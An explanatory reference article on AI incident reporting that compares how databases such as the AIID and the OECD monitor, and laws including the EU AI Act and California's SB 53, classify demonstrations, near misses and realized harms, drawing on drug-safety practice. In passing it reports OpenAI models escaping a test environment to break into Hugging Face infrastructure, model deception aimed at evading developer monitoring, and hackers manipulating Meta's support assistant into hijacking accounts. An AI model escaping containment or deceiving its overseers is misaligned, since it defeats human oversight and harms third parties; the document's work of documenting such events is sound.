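# Separating demonstrated vulnerabilities from realized harms in AI incident reporting

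## What incident databases record, and what drug safety offers as a model

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident database is a public collection of reports about events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Researchers, journalists and legislators use these databases to judge how much damage AI does in practice and whether that damage is growing. The reports come mainly from the press and from volunteers. Some describe a realized harm, an adverse effect that has already happened to someone or something. Others describe a demonstration, a test in which researchers made a system fail and nobody outside the test was harmed. A demonstration exposes a vulnerability, a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has.

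In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Rebecca Green had agreed to let an AI "scribe" transcribe her appointment with a urologist, and that the scribe added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page lists the case as incident 1695. A hypothetical laboratory paper on the same weakness might report that a team played 500 acted consultations to a similar scribe and found invented drug use in 20 of the notes.

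Adding the imagined test to the news story gives 2 reports, or 21 errors, but neither total is a meaningful measure. The test covers 500 consultations and involves no patient. The news story involves a harmed patient, but it can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many appointments such scribes transcribed correctly. If five more laboratories repeat the test, the number of reports rises from 2 to 7 while the number of harmed patients stays at one. The laboratory's 4% error rate is still useful as a measure of how the scribe performs under test conditions.

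Some incident records mix demonstrations with real events. A record dated 31 October 2026 in *AIM*, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), combines a German study with actual cheating by exam candidates who used smart glasses. The study showed that AI models paired with such glasses could solve over 80% of questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test. The monitor's software filed the study and the cheating as one incident.

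Headline numbers can mislead in a similar way. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a news report about incidents at OpenAI and other companies. The word "toll" suggests casualties, but most of these incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. In a TIME article on AI's growing potential for harm, Booth (2026) cited a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. That rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more attention from reporters.

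### The main collections

Sean McGregor founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, a small organisation, to maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the project to late 2018, with early help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors review it, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

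The AI Incident Database was modelled on aviation's incident records and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of software security flaws, according to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, published at the database's launch. Aviation investigators record events, whereas the CVE list catalogues weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The database's early collectors leaned towards events and left out results that were hypothetical, academic or without real harm. Today's editors keep such material under a separate label, "issue".

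The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the editors' current rules. A "report" is one source document, and an "incident ID" is the editors' own short account of an event, to which they may attach many reports. The editors record public allegations without trying to settle whether each one is true. They also choose what to research, and Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters among the 148 incident IDs added from May to July 2026 partly reflect those choices.

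The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A commercial news platform, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They also classify each article, and an event originally labeled an incident is changed to a hazard if most of its articles are classified as hazards, such as two out of three. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to be grouped as a separate event, so the same event can be counted twice.

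How AIM records an event can depend heavily on the wording of an article. Two records of 30 October 2026 concern the same reported theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the record labelled an incident, hackers used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money. In the record labelled a hazard, human hackers carried out the theft without AI. Counting both records would count the same theft twice.

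The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry describes it as independent and open. Charlie Pownall founded it, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. The public can submit cases through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, and reviewers check them against a user guide. Including controversies makes the scope much wider, since a backlash over a secretive system can qualify without demonstrable harm.

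MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and gathers no reports of its own. A language-model pipeline, built by the company Arcola AI, classifies them by risk, cause and severity. Agreement between the AIID and the tracker is therefore not independent confirmation. The severity ratings are also uncertain. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched that low baseline.

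| Collection | Size | Date of count | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 6,173 | 14 May 2026 | Reports; several may describe one event | McGregor |
| AIID | Incident 1697 | 19 September 2026 | Newest incident number, not a total | AI Incident Database |
| AIM | About 19,533 | 1 December 2026 | Incidents and hazards together | OECD |
| AIAAIC | Over 1,000 | Old and undated; not the current size | Incidents and controversies | beSpacific |
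| MIT tracker | 1,600 | Undated | AIID incidents, classified again | MIT AI Risk Initiative |

These numbers count different things, so they shouldn't be added or ranked. AIM is more than ten times the size of the AIID's incident list, largely because software scans the world's news for it every day and because it counts hazards, such as Poland's purchase of military drones, as well as incidents. Its total grew by 821 in the month to 1 December.

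Some collections are designed to separate weaknesses from harms. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, contrasts the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with the AI Vulnerability Database, which concentrates on weaknesses in systems. The *Agent Incident Registry*, from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, instead has "research demonstration" as one class of record and a separate field for whether a real party suffered harm. The registry's design is better for mixed material because it keeps both kinds of report and lets readers count them separately.

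### The path of a drug-safety report

Drug regulators have worked with voluntary, incomplete reports for decades, in a field called pharmacovigilance. The idea of borrowing from them has official backing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made "adverse event reporting" one of its eight policy principles for AI. The procedure is easiest to follow with an invented case.

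A patient develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new tablet. The doctor suspects the tablet and sends a case report to the regulator or the manufacturer. This is a spontaneous report, which means that someone noticed a possible problem and chose to report it, while nobody is monitoring everyone else who takes the tablet.

An assessor then gives the case a causality grade, which rates how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction in this one patient. Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026), in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, note that assessors mostly rely on clinical judgment, alone or with a standard tool such as the World Health Organization's scale. A high grade means that the drug probably injured this patient, but it does not indicate how many other patients the drug will injure.

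Next, analysts search the whole database for signals, which are patterns that justify a closer look. They might find that jaundice makes up a much larger share of the reports on this tablet than of those on other drugs. Ohta and colleagues do not count screening by frequency alone as an assessment of causality. That assessment requires someone to interpret the signal, for instance by checking whether another factor explains it.

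A study with a denominator comes only after that. If researchers find 12 cases of jaundice among 100,000 people who took the tablet and 3 among 100,000 similar people who did not, the difference of 9 extra cases per 100,000 users is an estimate of risk. Case reports alone could not produce this estimate, however many there were, because, as Ohta and colleagues point out, the databases are subject to underreporting, missing data, misclassification and reporting bias.

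AI incident reporting can mainly borrow this division of labour. Each stage supports one kind of claim, and case reports remain suspicions, however many there are, until someone does the later work. Most AI incident data is still at the case report stage. The AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they use the answer to decide whether an event belongs in the database, not to grade the strength of the evidence. A newspaper that turns an incident count into a statement about risk has skipped grading the evidence, looking for a signal and running a study.

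### Four minimum elements

Drug-safety staff first check that a case report is valid. International practice requires four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. An age, a sex or a set of initials can be enough to make someone identifiable without a name, because the purpose is to establish that a real person exists and to catch duplicates. The report does not have to prove that the drug caused the event, because the third element requires only suspicion.

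| Element | The scribe case | The imagined laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | Rebecca Green | None: actors read scripts |
| Identifiable reporter | ABC, which interviewed the patient | The paper's authors |
| Suspected product | The AI scribe | The scribe under test |
| Adverse event | A false drug claim in a medical record, and the distress it caused | None: the false notes describe nobody |

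The laboratory finding lacks the first and last elements, a patient and an adverse event. Better documentation cannot supply them, however rigorous, repeatable or alarming the demonstration is. Drug safety keeps toxicologists' findings from cells and animals in a separate file, which assessors use to learn which reactions to watch for.

The check is quick to apply to AI records and excludes many of them. In mid-September 2026 the newest entry on OECD's monitor was a study by the startup Emergence, in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand. The entry has a reporter and a product but no harmed party. An AIM record of 30 October concerns an AI agent that chose a gene therapy and guided a robotic injector into a live mouse's brain. The software labelled it an incident because of the "inherent risk", although no harm was reported, according to the software's own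 summary. The record has no adverse event, so it would not count as a case under the drug-safety rule.

One element, "patient", has to become "harmed party", because AI systems harm courts, companies and elections as well as individuals. The wider term is easier to satisfy. The AIID's vocabulary for harmed interests now includes "Epistemic integrity" and "Information integrity", and an editor could enter one of those for almost any false output. To keep the filter selective, a coder can require a particular person, organisation or proceeding that suffered the effect, and not accept an abstract interest alone.

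### Where the analogy fails

A 20-milligram tablet sold in March has the same composition as one sold in October, so reports from both months concern the same product. AI systems change while keeping the same name, and two reports about "ChatGPT" a year apart may well involve different models. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, lists data updates, retraining and fixes made after an incident among the points at which a system's behaviour can shift, and adds that behaviour depends closely on the setting in which people use it. The closest equivalent in drug safety is the batch number that assessors record for vaccines. A coder can similarly record the model version or, if that is unknown, the date of use. Dose has no good counterpart, because messages, hours and automated decisions are all possible measures and would rank the same users differently.

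Drugs also have approved uses, which give assessors a rough idea of who takes them and what illnesses those people already had. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of uses. The AIID's additions for May to July 2026 include language-model cases involving invented court citations, reinforced delusions and phishing websites. A lawyer and a suicidal teenager do not belong to the same exposed population, so a single harm rate for a chatbot would average over activities that have little in common.

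Deliberate misuse weakens the comparison with drug safety most. The typical drug case report concerns a patient who took a medicine to get better, although some people do abuse medicines. McGregor writes that AI "can be misused to do anything", and the MIT AI Risk Initiative tagged about half of all incidents in the AIID as intentionally caused. In the AIID's own groupings, scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual images account for 64 of the 148 incidents added from May to July.

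In many of these cases the injured person never used the system. A study that followed users and looked for harm among them would miss a woman whose neighbour makes fake nude images of her. The number of such cases also depends on how many people want to commit the offence, so it can double without any change to the software. Drug-safety methods therefore work best for accidents, such as the invented line in a medical record. For misuse, a coder needs to record who acted and with what intent before comparing one product's reports with another's.

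## How databases and laws define incidents, hazards and near misses

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on whether they include events that harmed nobody. Three examples illustrate the distinction. Researchers publish a paper showing that small changes to a stop sign make an image-recognition model misread it. A fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her father for money, but a bank clerk becomes suspicious and stops the £8,000 transfer. A patient dies after a hospital's AI triage tool wrongly rates the case as low priority.

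The paper is a demonstration, the stopped scam is a near miss and the death is a realized harm. The death seems the easiest of the three to classify, and the databases can record it. California's law on the most powerful AI models would probably not require anyone to report the death, but it does require reports of some deception by a model even when nobody is injured.

### Definitions in the databases

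The AIID began with a single category. McGregor's 2021 definition covered real-world harm that AI systems caused or nearly caused (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). People also submitted warnings and research results, which did not fit, and by late 2022 these had formed a backlog. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two tiers in response. An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The current definition of an incident also requires the harm or near harm to be to people, property or the environment.

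The split follows the distinction in computer security between weaknesses and events. People who run flawed software should fix it without waiting for a data leak, and McGregor and colleagues wanted issues to prompt repairs in the same way.

In a post announcing the change, McGregor and colleagues ruled that the altered street sign was not an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. They also excluded a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China because no harm had happened yet, and an article on deepfakes in online relationships because it lacked a specific case.

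Some submissions are harder to classify. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but no known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian. An editor could treat the system's existence as a violation of privacy, and so as a harm already under way. But human guards might impose much the same harms without the system, and the event would then not meet the database's requirement that it depend on AI. Filing the reports as issues keeps them available without deciding which view is right.

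An event classed as an "issue" may already have harmed people, because the definition includes undetected harm. A biased lending model could remain an issue for years while it wrongly rejects applicants. The word "alleged" also affects the counts. McGregor and colleagues write that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter definition, so a new lawsuit can turn an issue into an incident even if the facts are the same.

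The OECD draws the line elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
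- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of the same harms. Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards, so the stopped scam is an incident for the AIID and a hazard for the OECD. But if the call left the father seriously distressed, a coder could record psychological harm and classify the event as an OECD incident.

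The OECD defines a serious incident as one that involves death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or comparably serious harm to rights, property, communities or the environment. Several smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Under the clause on legal rights, an event can cause harm, and so count as an incident, without injuring anyone. Perset and Aranda give the example of a company that could infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary material, even before anybody uses the model. A coder who records only injuries will therefore miss many OECD incidents.

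According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". Like the OECD's incident and hazard together, this definition covers both actual and potential harm, but it also requires the event to take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A research paper rarely does. The stopped scam fits better, if someone makes it public. AIAAIC can still record a paper that causes an outcry, because the repository also covers controversies.

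CSET's harm framework, by contrast, is for classifying records that have already been collected. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. By this standard, the AI scribe's false entry in Rebecca Green's medical record is an intangible harm that occurred, unless it led to something like a wrong prescription. The AIID hosts the framework as one of several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

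According to Sidhu and colleagues, several classification schemes can coexist because each describes a different aspect of an event, but conflicting definitions of "incident" cause more trouble because legal duties depend on them.

Sources also define "hazard" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, follow safety science and describe a sequence. The image model's tendency to misread altered signs is a hazard, which becomes a situation when a car that relies on the model approaches such a sign. If the passenger brakes in time, the result is a near miss, and if the car crashes, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents that a hazard can lead to, whereas the OECD counts a near miss as a kind of hazard. A coder who merges datasets that use these two definitions by matching the word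 "hazard" will therefore combine different categories.

### What the European Union requires

Laws generally use narrower definitions than databases because laws impose duties on companies. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Neither the stop-sign paper nor the stopped scam would qualify. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that the definition leaves out near misses.

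The EU's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, but the OECD requires a *serious* violation of rights and the EU does not. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects one applicant, that could therefore be a serious incident under EU law but only an ordinary incident under the OECD's definition.

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines for providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, policing and medical devices. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) reproduces the main rule, which requires a provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues list shorter limits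 of 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

If the maker of the triage tool learns of the patient's death on 3 March, it must report the death by 13 March. It must report sooner if it concludes on 5 March that the tool probably contributed. Probable contribution is a lower standard than proof, much like the suspicion that is enough for a drug-safety report.

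It is not entirely clear whether Article 73 already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it does not cover Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. Under the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, everything without a special date applies from 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case reads the delay the same way in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as in force since August for AI in certain regulated products.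 Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, included incident reporting among the delayed rules, but it wrote before the final text existed.

As worded, Article 73 is in force at the end of 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among the delayed sections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. Few reports may arrive before December 2027, and their absence would be weak evidence of how many serious incidents occurred.

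The European Commission also seems not to have published final guidance on reporting serious AI incidents under the Act by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted its absence that summer. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, which it announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) aims to align the Act's reporting with the OECD's framework where possible.

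The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems built into very large online platforms. Anyone collecting these reports will need them from both the AI Office and national authorities.

The Act places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". This part of the Act has applied since August 2025, and the Commission published a template for it that November.

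In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU AI Act made this event reportable but may not cover future ones, and notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has since asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected.

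### California, New York and deception without injury

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. It concerns "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose ones, and requires their developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote its four categories, which in plain terms are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
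- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model against its developer, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

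Only the deception category requires no harm at all. The definition doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that developers find dangerous behaviour largely through their own monitoring. If a model gets around that monitoring, it is an early sign that the safeguards have stopped working, and the developer may not see the next problem coming. The law covers harms so large that waiting for the first one would be poor policy.

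The same category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". For example, researchers might give a model a goal, tell it that the developer plans to block that goal, and see whether it lies. If it does, they have demonstrated the behavior. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 of these tests and sees 30 lies, while its competitor runs none. Without the exclusion, the developer that ran the tests could face 30 reports while its competitor faced none, which would discourage testing.

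The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, so deception that turns up unexpectedly in a coding test is still covered by the rule if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could try to describe almost any test as designed to elicit deception. To apply the rule fairly, a regulator would need to see the developer's description of the test, written beforehand.

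Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have required much larger harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the main terms. Developers will have 72 hours to report, and the state's public records law will not cover the reports, so outside databases may never include them. The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its threshold for "catastrophic risk" is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

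The triage death therefore falls outside the American laws. A hospital's triage tool is unlikely to be a frontier model, and one death is not legally a catastrophe unless theft of weights or loss of control caused it. CSET reviewed AIID reports and found many harms from single-purpose systems and only a weak link between a model's capabilities and the risk of harm. Laws that use computing power to decide which models they cover will exclude such cases by design.

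### The three events under each definition

The table assumes that the facts are as described above and that the AI tool did contribute to the death.

| Definition | Published stop-sign attack | Voice-clone scam stopped by a clerk | Death after a wrong triage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Issue | Incident (near harm) | Incident |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard, unless the father's distress counts as harm to health | Serious incident |
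| AIAAIC | Probably not an incident | Incident, if it becomes public | Incident, if it becomes public |
| CSET harm framework | Potential harm | Potential financial loss | Tangible harm that occurred |
| Wei and Heim | Hazard | Incident (near miss) | Incident (harm event) |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable within 10 days, if the tool is high-risk |
| California, SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless it fits a listed category |
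| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless it fits a listed category |

These differences produce very different totals. Suppose there are 40 published attacks, 25 stopped scams and 10 deaths in a year, all like the ones above. The AIID would count 35 incidents and 40 issues, while the OECD would count 10 incidents and 65 hazards. EU authorities would receive at most 10 reports, and California would receive none. A journalist could truthfully report 35 incidents, 10 or none from the same 75 events.

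The pattern can reverse for other events. If a frontier model in ordinary use hides its actions from its developer's monitoring and nobody is hurt, California may require a report, but the EU's definition of a serious incident does not seem to cover the event.

### Whether potential harm should count

The most obvious reason to record potential harm is to give early warning. McGregor and colleagues describe issues as notices that an incident is likely unless the people deploying AI act. A carmaker that reads about the stop-sign attack can test its own software before anyone crashes. The argument is strongest where the first realized harm might be very large, as with California's deception category.

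Near misses also provide information that is hard to find elsewhere. The clerk who stopped the transfer knows what seemed wrong, perhaps that the father would not hang up the phone or that the payment was going to a new account. Other banks could train staff to look for the same signs. Neither a laboratory study of voice cloning nor a successful fraud would reveal what made the clerk suspicious. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

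Part of the case against counting hazards is that the number of events that "could plausibly" lead to harm has no limit, while realized harms are limited to what has actually happened. Every release of a better voice-cloning tool could plausibly lead to fraud, and so could every article about one. Perset and Aranda also include "AI-related risks" under hazards where those risks could lead to incidents. A hazard count may therefore rise because people are writing more about AI, even if the danger has not changed.

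A related worry is dilution, because an analyst who wants to study deaths has to find them among thousands of warnings. A reader who sees one combined total, such as the OECD monitor's, will probably mistake it for a count of victims.

McGregor and colleagues warned that people would quickly be overwhelmed if they had to index every event by hand. Companies face a similar problem, because their automated monitors can produce large numbers of alerts that staff must check. A legal duty to report every potential harm would also expose them to penalties. New York's fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch. A company that had to report every potential harm might put less effort into looking for near misses.

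Separate tiers are a good reply to the worry about dilution, but only if people keep them separate when they publish totals. Combining 40 issues and 10 deaths into a total of 50 makes the deaths look more numerous than listing the two counts side by side.

To reduce editors' work, McGregor and colleagues also proposed the "variant", an incident that involves the same causes and AI system as one already in the database and causes similar harms. If a checkpoint system misidentified 300 people, editors could record one incident and 299 variants without investigating each case from the beginning. This saves a lot of time but makes the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of people harmed, so a database that uses variants should publish both figures.

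Proposals for separate voluntary channels try to address the fear of penalties. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that they rarely combine learning from mistakes with punishing them, because the two goals require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their own errors to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need more than one system, for example a voluntary one for sharing safety information and a separate one that lets the public trigger an audit.

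Aviation already works roughly this way. In the United States, operators must report accidents, which involve injury, death or substantial damage, but they can choose whether to report lesser incidents unless an authority demands it. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Having several channels seems to add information. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources.

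AI incident reporting similarly needs reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some of those people will have seen failures that caused no harm and that no law requires them to report.

McGregor and colleagues suggested that a lower tier could come with an incentive, such as a waiver of penalties for companies that disclose an event before anyone has decided how to classify it. A company might then file a real injury as a near miss to obtain the waiver. A regulator could reduce this risk by withdrawing the waiver if the company knew that harm had already occurred.

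A harder objection is that companies may report little even with protection. Wei and Heim observe that the existing public databases lack industry support and that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society. Aviation's programmes had a regulator's backing and a workforce used to reporting. A voluntary AI channel would start with neither, and a low number of reports in its first years could easily reflect distrust.

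The arguments for recording potential harm are stronger for near misses than for hazards in general. The stopped scam has a date, an intended victim and a clerk who intervened, so an editor can check the account and recognise a duplicate. The statement that voice cloning could enable fraud has no such details. Databases would lose little by requiring a hazard record to name a specific system and describe how it could cause harm. The stop-sign paper and most good security research would still qualify, but general warnings about AI would not.

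## Coding a report step by step

Version 2 of the AIID's editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026, has detailed rules for deciding what counts as an incident. In it, Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask about each submission:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone could trace?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
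4. Did someone or something suffer harm, or come credibly close to it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A submission passes only if the answer to every question is yes. Suppose a company's AI training programme exposes employees' personal data because someone set the access controls wrongly. The event is real and it harmed people, but the AI did nothing to cause it, so the submission fails on question 3. If a chatbot goes offline and thousands of users complain, the submission normally fails on question 4 because annoyance does not count as harm, even when it affects many users, but an outage that interrupted emergency care would pass.

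The threshold for harm is fairly low. An unjustified account suspension, a court filing that a lawyer had to correct, or a brief injury to someone's reputation can all qualify. The AI system doesn't have to be the main cause.

### What the editors exclude by default

Atherton and McGregor list seven kinds of material that editors should normally keep out of the incident collection. Two cover most demonstrations: proof-of-concept attacks that nobody has used to cause harm, and benchmark failures, model errors or invented facts that stay inside testing or a private draft. The other five are forecasts and thought experiments, general criticism of a product, routine outages, stories in which AI is incidental, and aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events.

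These are defaults, so an editor can still admit a source of any of these kinds if it documents a concrete event that meets the tests for cause and harm. The exclusions depend on what an output led to, not on how bad it was. An editor would normally exclude a model that writes working malware during a safety test, but include a chatbot that invents one court case if a lawyer cites that case in a filing.

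A report of a security vulnerability is generally an issue. It becomes an incident if attackers use the weakness, if a real target comes credibly close to harm, or if the system's unsafe permissions lead to actual unauthorised access or control. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that began in April 2026, when hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link existing Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The hackers defaced some of the accounts and offered others for sale. If a researcher had discovered the same trick in March and tried it only on a test account, the report would have been an issue in the AIID, even though the software was equally weak.

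A failed attack can also count as near harm, but only if it had a real target, the chain of events is documented, and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented the harm. Editors should not treat every blocked probe as near harm.

### Failures that a safeguard contained

Atherton and McGregor apply a similar limit to accidents. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

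Without this rule, a database would contain little besides refusals, because large chatbot services refuse dangerous requests all the time. Recording each refusal would also make a well-protected product look worse than one with no safeguards, whose operator would have no refusals to report.

But the rule discards information about how often the underlying fault occurs. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots makes 200 dangerous movements a year, and the automatic shutdown works 99% of the time, so workers are at risk about twice a year. If a software update triples the dangerous movements to 600, failed shutdowns rise from 2 to about 6, which could easily be chance. Successful shutdowns rise from 198 to about 594, an increase too large to be chance, and a log of them would reveal the problem within weeks.

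The rule also depends on where the system ends. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. A passing worker who cuts the power is clearly outside the system, but a safety operator assigned to watch the robot and cut the power is arguably part of it, so two careful editors could classify the operator's intervention differently.

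The rule is reasonable for a public database built from news stories, where it excludes few cases because journalists rarely write about a robot that stopped itself. Companies and regulators with access to logs would lose many more cases by following it. They should record contained failures, but in a way that lets readers exclude them from a count of near misses.

### Why one label is not enough

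Researchers often use "incident" for collections that mix very different material. The dataset behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) has 1,331 child-related incidents, in which a minor plausibly experienced either harm or "a credible worst-case risk of harm". *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a security organisation's ranking of the main risks of language models against 6,639 "incidents". The part of that dataset labelled as AI harm contains only 342 of them, all from AIAAIC, and the other 6,297 are security records.

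A search can also mix demonstrated vulnerabilities with realized harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching records for 2025. The researchers read them and found that six concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three were general accounts that combined many cases. The safety tests matched the search because a chatbot had given the harmful response, but no suicidal person was using the chatbot in those tests.

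The label "incident" combines where an event happened, whether it hurt anyone, and how people know about it. These facts can vary independently. A product in ordinary use can fail without hurting anyone, and a test can harm outsiders if it reaches real systems. A coder who has to choose between "incident" and "issue" must decide which fact matters most, and readers can't recover the others from the label.

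### A record with separate fields

The record below combines the AIID's editorial rules with the drug-safety practice of grading cause separately from harm. It was made for this reference and is not an established standard.

| Field | Values | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory; test on a live product; ordinary use | Real attacks count as ordinary use |
| Affected party | A particular person, group, organisation or proceeding; none | Add the number affected, if known |
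| Outcome | None; near miss; harm | For a near miss, add what stopped it: a built-in safeguard, a person or system outside the product, or chance |
| Severity | Minor; moderate; severe; death | Rate each type of harm separately, and only harm that happened |
| Type of evidence | Controlled test; logs or internal records; official finding; admission; independent reporting; one party's allegation | Choose as many as apply |
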